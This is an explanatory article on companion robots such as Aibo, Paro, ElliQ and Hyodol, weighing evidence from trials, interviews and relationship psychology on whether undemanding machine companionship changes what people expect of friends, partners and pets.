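# Companion robots engineered to be easier than real relationships

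## What companion robots are and which demands they remove

A companion robot is a physical machine built mainly to provide company. Some look like animals, some like people, and one of the best known looks like a desk lamp. Sony began selling its robot dog Aibo in 1999. By 2026 several American states were paying for a talking tabletop robot for older residents, and South Korean local governments were giving talking plush dolls to people who live alone. An AI companion, by contrast, is software, usually a chatbot, that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support.

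Living companions make demands, which here means everything they require of someone: care, time, money, attention to their wishes, and bearing their illness and death. They also bring friction, which is the effort, disagreement, waiting, compromise and risk of refusal involved in dealing with another being. Companion robots reduce both, partly by design and partly because machines don't need to eat. It is unclear whether people who get used to that ease start to expect it from animals and from each other.

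### Three kinds of machine

Robot pets vary in how closely they imitate animals. Aibo, Sony's robot dog, is a close imitation. ABC News' *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes Aibo as a machine full of sensors and cameras that stores its name, its owner's face and the layout of its surroundings. It barks, cocks its head, waddles toward people and goes to "sleep". Paro, a furry robotic baby seal from Japan, does less. It responds to touch, sound and light by moving its head and flippers and making seal-like cries. Care homes use it mainly with people who have dementia.

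Familiar, a prototype from the American startup Familiar Machines & Magic, looks roughly like a small bear. It is about as tall as a small dog and has a fuzzy skin that senses touch. Crowe (2026) reports in *Inside Colin Angle's bid to build companion robots* that its cameras and microphones feed a compact AI model that interprets facial expressions, gestures and tone of voice. A second program, which the company trained on thousands of very short stories, then picks a response to fit the situation, the robot's memory and its "personality". Both programs run inside the robot, which has no screen and does not speak.

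Most care robots for older people speak. ElliQ, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, is a lamp-like head that swivels beside a touch screen. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Forget Gen Z* that it lights up and talks when someone enters the room, suggests exercises, gives medication reminders and places video calls to relatives. Hyodol, from South Korea, is a soft doll shaped like a seven-year-old child. It combines ChatGPT with scripts that its maker wrote after interviewing older people, and it sings, reminds its owner to eat and tells her it loves her. The Japanese robot BOCCO emo is a simpler device, 15 centimeters tall, with light, vibration and motion sensors. Its product page presents it chiefly as a way for families to keep in touch. Relatives type a message on a phone and the robot reads it out.

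Idealized partners take human form, and buyers choose many of their traits. A sex doll is a life-size figure with a face and body picked from a catalog, and it senses nothing. A sex robot adds a moving head, a voice and sometimes touch sensors. Embodied virtual partners are characters shown on a display, such as the animated companion inside a glass cylinder built by the Japanese company Gatebox. The line between this group and ordinary friendship robots is blurry. Koetsier (2026), in *Robots*, writes that the humanoid maker Realbotix wants its machines to be friends, while most of the industry is working on walking, lifting boxes and doing laundry.

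### What "easier" consists of

"Easier" covers at least six separate design choices, and a manufacturer can make one without making the others.

Bodily care is the most obvious demand that companion robots remove, since they don't eat or need walks. St. Marianna University School of Medicine, near Tokyo, uses both Aibo and real dogs to cheer up patients. The real dogs need food and care and can be temperamental, but Manabu Komori, a doctor there, would not call the robot better. Robots still need some upkeep, such as charging and repairs, and they save the buyer labor more than money. ElliQ's fees start at $250 to join and $40 a month, or $730 in the first year, and Familiar's makers expect it to cost about as much as owning a dog.

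Companion robots also spare their owners a pet's illness and death. According to AP's *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), Brenda and Brian Marquis, a couple in New Hampshire, had outlived two service dogs when they turned to a robot called Robbie, which rolls into their living room several times a day and offers to start an exercise session. Robbie is more a helper than a companion, but companion robots have the same advantage over dogs. People who take in a dog should expect to outlive it, whereas a broken robot can be repaired for as long as someone supplies the parts. Owners may still grieve when repair is no longer possible, and some in Japan held funerals for early Aibos that nobody could fix any more.

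Refusing someone is different from judging them. A dog often refuses its owner but hardly judges them, while a friend does both. The Hyodol doll does neither. Kim Ji-hee, who heads the company that makes it, wanted a doll that would "love its users unconditionally". *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026), an AFP story published by Geo News, quotes one owner, 78-year-old Bang Chun-ja, who has been through a difficult divorce and severe depression. Bang said that nothing is harder at that age than being hurt by people, and that "when I'm with Hyodol, I never get hurt".

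A person elsewhere may still be assessing the user to some extent. With the user's consent, Hyodol's maker shares recordings about sleep, mood, meals and pain with welfare workers, so a caseworker might learn about a skipped meal even though nobody in the room disapproved of it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ*, ElliQ's software estimates how well its user is coping with daily tasks and alerts clinicians to changes.

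The word "undemanding" is least accurate when applied to the user's time. ElliQ starts conversations on its own, and Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower who has had one for about four years, says he sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while. Hyodol demands more. It plays the line "I waited for you all day" when its owner comes home, and it asks for pats on the head and a share of snacks it cannot eat. This is simulated need, a machine's designed display of hunger, loneliness, fear or fatigue with no known feeling behind it. Kim included it deliberately, telling AFP that many older Koreans have spent their lives providing for a family and feel empty once nobody needs them.

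So some makers remove demands and then add imitations of them. The difference is in what happens when an owner ignores them. A neglected dog suffers and a neglected friend remembers it, but a neglected doll, as far as anyone knows, isn't harmed, and its owner can pick up the next day where they left off.

Finally, a robot cannot decide to leave, whereas friends move away or lose interest and partners break up. The owner still depends on the robot's manufacturer, which can stop supporting the product.

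The table compares typical cases. Plenty of real dogs and real friends will not fit it.

| Demand | Dog | Friend | Robot pet | Talking care robot | Idealized partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily care | Food, walks, vet | Now and then, in illness | Charging, repairs | Power, Wi-Fi, repairs | Cleaning and storage for a doll; little for a virtual partner |
| Illness and death | Usually within the owner's lifetime | Yes | Breakdown | Breakdown | Wear, or software shutdown |
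| Refusal or disagreement | Refuses often, never argues | Both | Little, and only by design | Little, though reminders can nag | None unless the designer adds it |
| Claims on time | Daily, at fixed hours | Negotiable, but real | Owner can switch it off | Speaks first; user can dismiss it | Only when the owner wants |
| Judgment | Very little | Yes | None | None from the device; staff may see data | None |
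| Leaving | Rare | Possible at any time | Only if the maker ends support | Only if the maker or funder stops | Only if the maker ends or changes the software |

A dog rarely judges its owner and never argues, so a robot pet mainly removes the work of caring for an animal and the grief of losing it. A talking robot or an idealized partner removes what makes a friend or spouse difficult, such as judgment and argument. Getting used to one kind of robot may not have the same effects as getting used to the other.

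### The market in late 2026

Sony's robot dog Aibo, the most famous robot pet, is no longer on sale. The Straits Times' *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan* (2026) reports that Sony said on June 25, 2026 it would stop selling Aibo in Japan when stocks ran out, but would continue to offer repairs and to market the robot in the United States. By late November, the Associated Press described Aibo as sold out and no longer in production. Sony now takes back robots from owners who have to give them up, repairs and upgrades them, and places them in hospitals and other facilities. Sony does not disclose how many it has sold, but Crowe gives reported figures of more than 150,000 for the first run, which ended in 2006, and more than 20,000 in Japan soon after the 2018 relaunch.

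The most ambitious newcomer is Familiar, which Colin Angle, co-founder of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, unveiled in May 2026 and expects to start selling in 2027. The Next Web's *The man who put a Roomba in every home* described it as a plush robot meant to replace the reader's dog. Its makers reject that description. Angle thinks a robot dog would fall short of expectations, saying, "If I try to make a robot dog, I disappoint." Co-founder Ira Renfrew told Banino (2026), in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot*, that it "is not a pet replacement", and said the test of success would be whether owners end up more connected to their own lives. The denial may be sincere, but it is a little hard to reconcile with a furry robot that is the size of a dog and costs about as much as one. Casio sells a more modest robot, Moflin, which is furry, fits in the hand, weighs about 260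 grams and moves only its head, according to the manufacturer's data in Mchunu (2026), *Casio Moflin Review (2026)*.

Governments pay for some care robots. In March 2026 Washington became the first state to let Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, reimburse ElliQ. Wisconsin, Florida and New York provide it to selected groups, according to Pluribus News' *As America's population ages, states are looking to AI*. It is unclear how many Hyodol dolls are in use. The company told AFP there were about 14,500, including dolls that individuals own, governments rent out and nursing homes use. *7살 손주 '효돌이'로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통* (구, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, puts the number at about 500 across 185 local governments. Private and nursing-home dolls could explain some of the difference, but the difference is very large.

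### How to read the evidence

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase (2025) tested the robot BOCCO emo in a randomized trial of people aged 65 or over around Tokyo who lived alone and felt lonely. A computer randomly assigned 36 of them to four weeks with the robot and 37 to a control group without it. Random assignment should make the two groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, but small groups can still differ by chance. Among the people who finished this trial, 14 of 34 in the robot group had a history of heart disease, compared with 4 of 34 in the control group.

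Murayama and Takase measured loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a 20-item questionnaire. Each item scores from 1 to 4, so totals run from 20 to 80, and higher totals mean more loneliness. The robot group's average fell by 3.7 points and the control group's by 0.6, so the estimated effect is the difference, 3.1 points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.4 to 5.9 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true effect. This interval excludes zero, but it includes benefits ranging from barely noticeable to fairly useful.

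Researchers often compare results from different questionnaires by converting them to an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores). By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Murayama and Takase planned their trial assuming a standard deviation of 10 points, which would make a difference of 3.1 points a d of about 0.3.

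Trained human operators wrote BOCCO emo's conversational replies, day and night, so the control group went without both the robot and the operators' replies. The trial therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from the machine and how much from the operators. The participants also knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers.

Studies without a control group are weaker still, because lonely people who sign up for something at a bad moment often feel somewhat better a month later anyway. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* makes this criticism of a pilot study in which 15 older adults improved after repeated sessions with the Japanese robot Lovot. The same criticism applies to the ElliQ pilot in Washington State, where 95% of participants reported reduced loneliness, since the published account mentions no comparison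 group. Even a good trial can lose its control group in later analysis. In *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, researchers pooled before-and-after scores from everyone in the BOCCO emo trial, including the control group, which had by then also spent four weeks with the robot. The pooled scores can suggest which people improved most, but there is no group left without a robot for comparison.

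Survey correlations are also hard to interpret. If a survey found that owners of companion robots are lonelier than other people, the robots might have made them lonely, lonely people might be more likely to buy robots (self-selection), or a bereavement might have led to both the loneliness and the purchase. The correlation would look the same in all three cases, and adjusting for factors such as age or income only helps with differences that the researchers measured.

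Robot trials are slow and expensive. In this trial, staff had to visit every home twice, to set up the robot and to collect it. A chatbot experiment can enroll far more people over the internet, assign them at random to an agreeable or a less agreeable version, and record every word. This is why much of the best evidence on how undemanding company affects people's expectations comes from software. That evidence has some relevance to robots because the two kinds of product are becoming more alike in how they hold a conversation. Hyodol already talks through ChatGPT, and ElliQ has added large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

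The rest of the experience may not transfer. People can hold or stroke a robot, it is in the room when they come home, and visitors see it and may talk about it. Angle argues that touching something produces a bodily response that screens do not, which would make robots the stronger influence, but he has a robot to sell. A body could also weaken that influence by adding small inconveniences that chatbots don't have. A robot gets in the way and runs out of battery, and at St. Marianna a nurse had to go looking for an Aibo that had wandered off.

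## How an easy companion could change what people expect of each other

Sherry Turkle of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began studying people's attachments to robots in 1997. Over the next decade, she sent Furbies, which are furry talking toys, home with schoolchildren and watched nursing-home residents with Paro, the robot seal. Much of the worry about easy companionship goes back to this work. In *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, Turkle (2007) asked, "is there a chance that human relationships will just seem too hard?"

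A graduate student said she would trade in her boyfriend for a "sophisticated Japanese robot" if it behaved in a caring way. She wanted a feeling of civility in the house and was happy to supply the illusion of a real companion herself. Jonathan, a 74-year-old in a Massachusetts nursing home, had a robotic baby doll and wished it were smarter, because he would rather talk about his problems to a robot than to a person. "The robot wouldn't criticize me," he said. At a museum exhibit with a live Galapagos turtle, a ten-year-old girl told Turkle she would prefer a robot turtle because the real one's water looked dirty.

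Turkle's explanation is that some people need those around them to stay in tune with their moods, and those around them eventually fail. A machine that seemed alive and never disappointed anyone would have an advantage over people, whom Turkle calls "the always-resistant human material". The interviews show that some people prefer a machine for some purposes, but not that a machine changed anybody. The graduate student had no robot, and Jonathan may have disliked criticism long before he had the doll.

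Turkle reports that one of her own interviewees preferred a person, even a sadistic one, to a robot. Richard, a former colleague of hers who was severely disabled in a car accident, recalled that one aide at his rehabilitation center had pulled him by the hair and another had dragged him by his tubes. He said a robot would never do that, but "that person who dragged me by my tubes had a story", and he could find out what it was.

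### The case for friction

In *Against frictionless AI*, the psychologists Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) suggest why the missing difficulty might matter. They start with intellectual work. People remember information better when they struggle to retrieve and reorganize it, and they find more meaning in tasks that take effort. Moderate friction helps, but too much overwhelms people. Zohar and colleagues then extend the argument to relationships. Friends disagree with us, want us to listen when we would rather talk, and need us at inconvenient times. The psychologists think these demands deepen a friendship and provide corrective feedback that a flattering chatbot doesn't.

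The extension is plausible, but the inverted U comes from research on effort and meaning, and no such curve is presented for friendships. So it is hard to say how much friction a friendship needs. Some friction surely does no good, as Richard's experience of the rehabilitation center suggests.

A more unusual claim is that loneliness is a biological signal like hunger or pain. It gets people to message a friend they haven't seen for months or accept an invitation they would normally decline, and it makes them more willing to have difficult conversations. An AI companion may remove that signal by easing the discomfort. On this view, a companion that relieves loneliness could still do harm, as an appetite suppressant would harm someone who needed to eat.

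Zohar and colleagues limit the claim considerably. The signal is of little use to an 85-year-old widow with no family or friends to turn to, and they think denying AI companions to people like her would be cruel. They worry most about adolescents, who are still learning to form friendships and romances.

### Routes to harm and routes to benefit

At least four different things could go wrong here, and any of them could happen without the others.

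An easy companion could lead people to expect more of each other. Someone used to a companion that never interrupts or sulks may start to find a friend rather hard work, even though the friend hasn't changed.

A person who takes every grievance to a robot gets less practice at arguing with people and making up afterwards, which affects their skill rather than their judgment. *Social friction vs. cognitive efficiency*, a comparison of asking people for help with asking AI, explains the danger in terms of cognitive behavioral therapy. Avoiding a feared situation brings relief, which encourages more avoidance, and the fear persists because the person never learns that criticism is manageable. *Emotional AI and the rise of pseudo-intimacy* similarly warns that people who mainly deal with machines that always validate them may struggle to tolerate real people, although it calls the existing long-term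 evidence preliminary. The robot only reduces practice if the person would otherwise have taken the grievance to someone instead of brooding alone.

When Zohar and colleagues compare loneliness to hunger, the harm they have in mind is a weaker motive to seek people out. The roboticist Tony Prescott and the neuroscientist Julie Robillard dispute that sort of comparison. In *Are friends electric?* (2020), they point out that thirst and hunger correct an immediate deficit that would otherwise threaten life, whereas the social drive does not. People also look to different people for different kinds of relationship. If that is right, a robot might relieve the silence of an empty house and leave the wish for a confidant or a lover intact. This weakens the hunger analogy, but the worry remains, because a companion would only have to dull the discomfort enough for its owner to skip a party.

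Displacement is a shift of time or attention from people to a machine. It can happen without any change in what the user wants or expects, and even through somebody else's choices. Turkle observed that many families find it easier to leave an elderly parent playing with a robot than staring at a wall or a television. If visitors leave sooner as a result, the parent loses company without coming to prefer the robot.

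An easy companion could also help in three ways. One is rehearsal, or practicing with a patient machine before trying the same thing with people. Prescott and Robillard cite robots used to train autistic children to make eye contact, take turns and start an interaction. The difficulty is transferring these skills from an endlessly patient robot to interactions with other children.

The supplement hypothesis is that a companion makes people feel better and so frees them to socialize. Prescott and Robillard suggest that robots can strengthen people's sense of self-worth, which might encourage them to look for relationships. A robot can also bring people together more directly by giving them something to talk about, which is known as a mediator effect. In one community of older adults, robots prompted conversations among residents and drew them into the shared space. The evidence for either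 effect was thin when Prescott and Robillard wrote. In a review they describe, nine of 95 studies of social robots with older people reported an effect on relationships.

The simplest benefit of a companion robot is company for people who have none. Richard told Turkle that anyone in his position who was looking for a robot was really looking for a person and couldn't find one. Someone like that treats the robot as second best, so it seems unlikely to raise their expectations of other people.

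The supplement hypothesis and the weaker-motive argument both assume that the companion relieves loneliness, but the first predicts that people will then go out more and the second that they will stay home more. A trial that measures only loneliness therefore cannot show which is right. For example, both predict the drop in loneliness found in the BOCCO emo trial.

### The comparison-level model

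The idea of a raised standard has a standard formulation in social psychology, which John Thibaut and Harold Kelley introduced in 1959. Rusbult (1980), in *Commitment and Satisfaction in Romantic Associations*, restates it. The outcome of a relationship is its rewards minus its costs, with each weighted by how much it matters to the person. The comparison level is the average outcome that the person has come to expect, from past relationships and from looking at those of similar people. Three equations follow:

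- outcome = rewards − costs
- satisfaction = outcome − comparison level
- dependence = outcome − best available alternative

Satisfaction is how good a relationship feels, and dependence is how much better it is than the person's best alternative, which can be another relationship or being alone.

Suppose, with invented numbers on an arbitrary scale, that a friend provides rewards of 8 and requires effort of 3, for an outcome of 5. The user has come to expect 4, so they are satisfied with the friend by a margin of 1. Then the user gets a companion robot. It provides rewards of only 6 but requires effort of only 0.5, for an outcome of 5.5.

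The effect on satisfaction with a friend depends on whether the robot changes what the user expects from company. If it does, and carries 40% of the weight, the comparison level rises from 4 to 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5.5 = 4.6, and satisfaction with the friend falls from 1 to 0.4, although the friend's behavior hasn't changed. If the user judges robots and people by separate standards, the comparison level stays at 4 and satisfaction at 1.

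The alternative to seeing the friend changes in both cases. Suppose an evening alone used to be worth 3 and an evening with the friend 5, so seeing the friend was 2 points better than staying in. Staying in now means an evening with the robot, which is worth 5.5, half a point more than seeing the friend.

| | No robot | Robot counts toward the standard | Robot filed apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison level for people | 4 | 4.6 | 4 |
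| Satisfaction with the friend | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Best alternative to the friend | 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Dependence on the friend | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Putting robots in a separate category from friends protects the user's opinion of a friend, but the user may still spend fewer evenings with them. A user could sincerely say that no robot compares with a real friend and still stay at home more often. The negative number means that the user would choose the robot on any given night, though people can keep both a friend and a robot.

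The conclusion also depends on how good the robot is. The comparison level rises only because the robot's 5.5 is above the old standard of 4. A dull robot worth 3 would lower the standard to 3.6, and satisfaction with the friend would rise to 1.4. Even with the better robot, the friend would fall below the user's standard only if the robot had more than about two-thirds of the weight.

The model adds effort and reward together, but Turkle and Zohar and colleagues worry about effort in particular. People might keep a separate standard for how much effort company should take. A robot that is easy but dull could then make a friend seem both more rewarding and more tiring.

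In Rusbult's own experiment, 171 students imagined being someone whose partner had moved either 60 or 1,000 miles away. The greater distance made the relationship harder to maintain and less satisfying, but it had no statistically significant effect on commitment. An attractive alternative partner did lower commitment. The students were reacting to a story about human rivals, so the evidence for robots is indirect. It suggests that a companion robot could weaken people's commitment to their friends more by being a good alternative than by making those friends seem tiresome.

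The simple model leaves out several things that keep people together. *The Investment Model of Commitment Processes* (Rusbult, Agnew and Arriaga, 2011) argues that few relationships would last if people stayed only while they felt good and had no better option. People also invest in each other through time, confidences and shared friends, and they would lose those investments by leaving. Rusbult's formula for commitment therefore adds investments to the outcome before subtracting the alternative. If shared history with the friend is worth 2, commitment in the example is 5 + 2 − 5.5 = 1.5, which favors the friend over the robot. Committed people also tend to play down tempting alternatives. In one of Rusbult's studies, which followed couples over time, the burdens of the relationship grew for those who stayed together, so people can evidently want to keep a relationship that takes increasing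 effort.

A new acquaintance has none of this protection. If easy companions do harm, people would probably first put less effort into making new friends, and only later, if at all, treat old friends worse. Adolescents would therefore be more at risk than people in long marriages, and Zohar and colleagues also expect the harm to occur among adolescents.

### Do people use one standard or two?

Prescott and Robillard give several reasons to think that people can value an unequal relationship without expecting every relationship to be like it. They dispute the view, which goes back to Aristotle, that the best friendships rest on equality, mutual goodwill and shared values, so that friendship with a machine must fall short. Many valued human relationships also fall short of that standard. Caring for a vulnerable person is rarely equal, and admiration for a celebrity goes only one way. Relationships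 with pets don't meet the standard either, yet people hold pets up as models of loyalty.

This is a convincing defense of one-sided relationships, but it only partly answers the worry about expectations. People have long had dogs and favorite singers without, as far as anyone can tell, demanding that their friends be as devoted as a dog or as undemanding as a singer on the radio. That is some reason to think they keep separate standards. But a dog can't discuss a bad day at work, and a singer on the radio doesn't answer. A robot that talks, remembers and sympathizes does much more of what a friend does, which makes it easier to judge the two by the same standard.

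Turkle's interviews with children offer a little evidence that people may keep their expectations of robots and of people separate. The children distinguished an "animal kind of alive and a Furby kind of alive", and Turkle wonders whether they will one day speak of a people kind of love and a robot kind of love. Turkle seems to see that as a loss, but under the comparison-level model it would be reassuring, because children who kept the two apart would not think less of their friends for not behaving like Furbies. It is uncertain whether the distinction holds for machines that can hold a conversation, which a Furby could barely do.

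Prescott and Robillard also object that critics often start by assuming excessive use, such as a robot that replaces nearly all of an older person's human contact, and then describe the harm. They want critics to set out each causal step from introducing a robot to the bad outcome, so that researchers can check whether the steps are likely. This is a fair demand, and it applies equally to hopes about rehearsal and self-worth. Prescott and Robillard do accept that some uses call for caution, especially using robots to take over part of a parent's role with young children.

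### Contrast effects in other settings

If exposure to something ideal makes ordinary people seem worse, the effect should not be limited to robots. Psychologists have looked for it mainly in studies of physical attractiveness.

The best-known experiments, by the evolutionary psychologist Douglas Kenrick, started from the fact that after a hand has been in cold water, the next thing it touches feels warmer than it is. In a 1977 study described in Slate (2016), Kenrick asked male students at Montana State University to rate a photograph of an average-looking woman. Students who had just watched an episode of *Charlie's Angels*, a television series with glamorous female leads, gave lower ratings than students who had not been watching television. In 1989 Kenrick and colleagues showed people in relationships either abstract paintings or nude centerfolds and then asked about their partners. Men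 who saw the centerfolds reported less attraction to and love for their partners. Women's answers showed no effect. Kenrick thought the pictures had changed the men's assumptions about "the universe of possibilities". In the comparison-level model, this explanation is as much about alternatives as about standards.

The 1989 result did not hold up when Rhonda Balzarini and three colleagues at the University of Western Ontario repeated the experiment with Kenrick's advice and more recent centerfolds. Slate reported that they recruited 223 people online, more than three times the original number. In an interview with Dolan (2017, *Study*), Balzarini said that three replications had found no sign that centerfolds reduced men's attraction to their partners or love for them. She thinks the small original sample may have exaggerated a very small effect or produced a false positive.

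Kenrick said he was "shocked", but praised the work as "one of the cleaner, nicer nonreplications". He suggested that online participants might have paid less attention, or that pornography is now so common that "the damage has been done" and one more picture changes nothing. The second explanation is possible but hard to test, because the result would also be null if there were no effect at all. Still, short experiments can miss a standard that shifts over years.

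A newer experiment found the effect again, but only in heterosexual men. Dolan (2025), in *Heterosexual men rate partners less favorably after pornography exposure*, reports that the psychologist Alicia McLean randomly assigned 144 adults in relationships to watch half an hour of a pornographic pirate film, an ordinary pirate adventure or an animated one. Heterosexual men who saw the pornographic film rated their partners as less attractive and desirable than men who saw the other films did. Women showed no such difference. About two-thirds of the participants were women, which leaves only about 48 men, or roughly 16 per film, and not all of them were heterosexual. The result therefore deserves less weight than three replications designed to test the effect in men.

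Speed dating provides better evidence because the people are real and the decisions have consequences. *Contrast Effects in Sequential Decisions* (Bhargava and Fisman, 2014) found that daters were less likely to say yes to someone if the previous person had been attractive. Men accounted for almost all of the effect. Only recent partners mattered, which fits a brief error of perception better than daters learning what to expect. *The impact of emotions on romantic judgments* (2019) found that the happier or more excited speed daters felt after one partner, the less attracted they were to the next, which is closer to the case of meeting a person after a pleasant robot.

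Context can also pull judgments toward the comparison point, which psychologists call assimilation. In *Context effects on the perceived physical attractiveness of faces*, people looked at photographs in sets of three, and an average face seemed more attractive when it was between two attractive ones. The economists Graeber and Enke (2026) propose in *Comparisons* that whether judgments move toward or away from a comparison point depends on what it describes. Knowing the typical hourly wage, an input to a decision, pushes the decision away from that wage, while knowing typical daily earnings, a result, pulls the decision toward those earnings. If this applies to companions, which is speculative, a robot's patience might make a friend seem impatient, while a habit of enjoying company might make people expect to enjoy the friend's company too.

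None of these experiments used a robot, and most of them are about looks. They make it fairly plausible that the first person someone meets after a delightful hour with a machine will seem a little dull, and that this impression will soon fade. They give much weaker support for a raised comparison level, which would be a lasting change in what people expect of their partners and friends.

### What each route predicts

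Asking users whether their standards have risen is unlikely to reveal much. Rusbult did not try to measure comparison levels because she thought most people can't separate what they get from what they expect. A better method is to have users and non-users judge the same person or remark, and to record what they do as well as how they feel.

| Route | What should happen if it operates | What would count against it |
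|---|---|---|
| Raised standard | Users rate the same friend or the same remark lower than non-users do, and the gap lasts | Users enjoy the machine and rate people as before |
| Lost practice | Users handle a disagreement worse or avoid it more, even if they like their friends as much as ever | Skill and confidence with people hold steady |
| Weaker motive | Loneliness falls, and users start fewer calls and visits | Loneliness falls and users start as many as before |
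| Displacement | Hours with people fall, through the user's choice or the visitors' | The machine takes time from television or from being alone |
| Rehearsal | Skills practiced on the machine appear with people, including impatient ones | Skills appear only with the machine |
| Relief that frees someone to socialize | Users feel better first and then start more contact | Users feel better and contact doesn't increase |
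| Company where none is available | The most isolated users benefit most, with little change in human contact | Benefits go mainly to people who already have company |

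## Robot pets compared with living animals

Nobody has to feed a robot pet, walk it or clean up after it. Two small experiments have compared Sony's Aibo with real dogs, but in both, someone other than the participants looked after the dogs. The experiments can therefore show how good a companion the robot is, but not whether the work it saves makes up for any shortfall.

### Visits to nursing homes

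In *Animal-assisted therapy and loneliness in nursing homes*, Banks, Willoughby and Banks (2008) compared three groups of nursing-home residents. One group had a weekly half-hour visit from Sparky, a nine-year-old mongrel. Another had the same visits from Aibo, and a control group had neither. Marian Banks, one of the researchers and Sparky's owner, carried out the visits over eight weeks. Residents answered questions about their loneliness at the start and after seven weeks.

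Both visited groups became less lonely than the control group and scored high on a questionnaire about attachment to pets. According to Medical Xpress' *Faux Fido eases loneliness in nursing home residents* (2008), the results for Sparky, the dog, and Aibo, the robot, showed no statistically significant difference on either measure, which surprised William Banks, the study's senior researcher. Attachment did not explain the benefit, since the residents who grew fondest of their visitor were not especially likely to become less lonely.

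Sources give different numbers of residents for the study. Medical Xpress, which published the university's press release, gives 38 in three homes. The review *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents* (Abbott, Orr and colleagues, 2019) lists 42, while another review, *Interventions to reduce social isolation and loneliness during COVID-19 physical distancing measures*, gives 38. Both reviews class the study as a randomized trial, although its abstract mentions neither random assignment nor the number of residents. On either count, each group had only about 13 or 14 people. A study with groups that small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between dog and robot only if the difference is about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large. Sparky could therefore have been much better than Aibo without the study detecting it.

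Sara Kiesler, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press that the benefit over the control group might have come from the person who brought the robot into the room. That person, Marian Banks, did not interact with the residents during visits, but she still came every week. Kiesler suggested comparing the Aibo visits with visits from someone who brings a stuffed animal or a candy bar.

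According to the review *Animal-Assisted Therapy in Dementia*, Schuurmans and colleagues studied people with dementia and compared a dog and a robot with visits from the handler alone. Both the dog and the robot increased engagement, so the handler's presence did not explain the whole effect. The dog led to more social interaction than the robot did. But in *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot*, a trial in New Zealand, residents talked to and touched the robot seal Paro more than they did the dog that lived in their home, possibly because they were used to the dog.

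### A month with each

In *Social bonding between humans, animals, and robots*, Klumpe, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) gave 19 female students at Auburn University in Alabama a month with a dog and a month with an Aibo, in random order. Each month had 12 sessions of petting, playing and practicing commands. The dogs were Labrador retrievers from the university's odor-detection program and lived in its kennels. The researchers reset each Aibo before pairing it with a new student, which erased what it had learned from the previous student.

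The first measure was oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding. The students gave urine samples before and after their first, sixth and twelfth sessions with each companion. Over the month, the change in oxytocin during a session rose with the dogs and fell with the Aibos, and the difference between the two trends was statistically significant. The gap between dog and robot was widest at the last session, but that comparison included only eight women and was not quite significant (p = 0.064; the usual threshold is 0.05).

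The students also reported stronger attachment to the dogs, with a large effect size (d = 1.02) in a simple comparison of the two scores. The difference was not significant in a fuller statistical model that also accounted for the order of the two months and each student's openness to new experiences. Klumpe and colleagues suggest that the sample was too small for a model with so many factors. The students also answered a questionnaire on whether a nice companion robot could be as good as a companion dog. Of 38 responses, some from the same student at different times, 79% were "no".

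Dogs are probably better companions than Aibos for people like these students, all but one of whom had owned a dog. But the evidence is less solid than the paper's subtitle suggests with its claim that dogs "outperform" their robotic replicas.

The experiment also provides rare but weak evidence on whether an easy companion makes people less receptive to a more demanding one. Fifteen students answered the questionnaire more than once. Three went from thinking that a robot could equal a dog to thinking it couldn't, and two went the other way, so time with a robot did not noticeably lower their opinion of dogs. However, students who started with Aibo had lower oxytocin changes across both months than students who started with a dog, as one might expect if the robot had dulled their response to the dog that followed. A simpler follow-up test did not find this difference, and each group had only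 about ten women.

Differences in participants and study design may explain why the robot did as well as the dog in St. Louis but worse in Alabama. The nursing-home residents in St. Louis were older than the Alabama students and probably had fewer visitors of any kind. They also met only one of the two companions, whereas every student met both. People may find a robot dog satisfying until they can compare it with a real one. That would fit the comparison-level model, in which satisfaction depends on what a person has come to expect, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

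### What people believe about robot dogs

Most owners don't seem to think a robot dog is much the same sort of thing as a real one, so they may be less likely to carry expectations from one to the other. University of Washington researchers analyzed postings on three online forums about Aibo (University of Washington, 2002). Most posters attributed some lifelike physical properties to their robot, but few discussed it in moral terms. They did not believe that Aibo deserved respect, had rights or could be held responsible for what it did. Klumpe and colleagues, who cite the same research, say the owners found the robot engaging because it seemed alive, but still regarded it as technology in a one-sided relationship that they could pause at any time.

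The nursing-home residents in St. Louis made a similar distinction. Their scores were as high for Aibo as for Sparky on general attachment and on items about a pet taking the place of people, and lower for Aibo only on items about animal rights and welfare. Affection evidently doesn't depend on believing that the robot has interests of its own. In a study of Paro that Abbott and colleagues reviewed, a resident said of the robot, "I know it is an inanimate object but I can't help but love her."

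Children distinguish less strictly than adults between robot pets and living animals, but they still see differences. *A randomized controlled trial of the effects of dog-assisted versus robot dog-assisted* (Van Der Steen, Kamphorst and Griffioen, 2025) summarizes several studies of children with the robot dog Aibo. In one, children aged 7 to 15 treated Aibo like a real dog but were more likely to say that a real dog was sociable or had a moral sense. In another, children thought of Aibo as a technical pet and often called it a "dog", while adults were more likely to compare it to a machine. In a small pilot study, children aged three to six approached the robot more often than a live dog, but also refused contact with it more often (30.5% of cases, compared with 18.2% for the dog).

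The students in Alabama thought real dogs had free will and a wider range of emotion and personality than Aibo. They tended to see Aibo's behavior as a manufactured imitation of these traits. Aibo adapts to its owner, and Sony describes the result as a personality, but the owner can erase it and start again.

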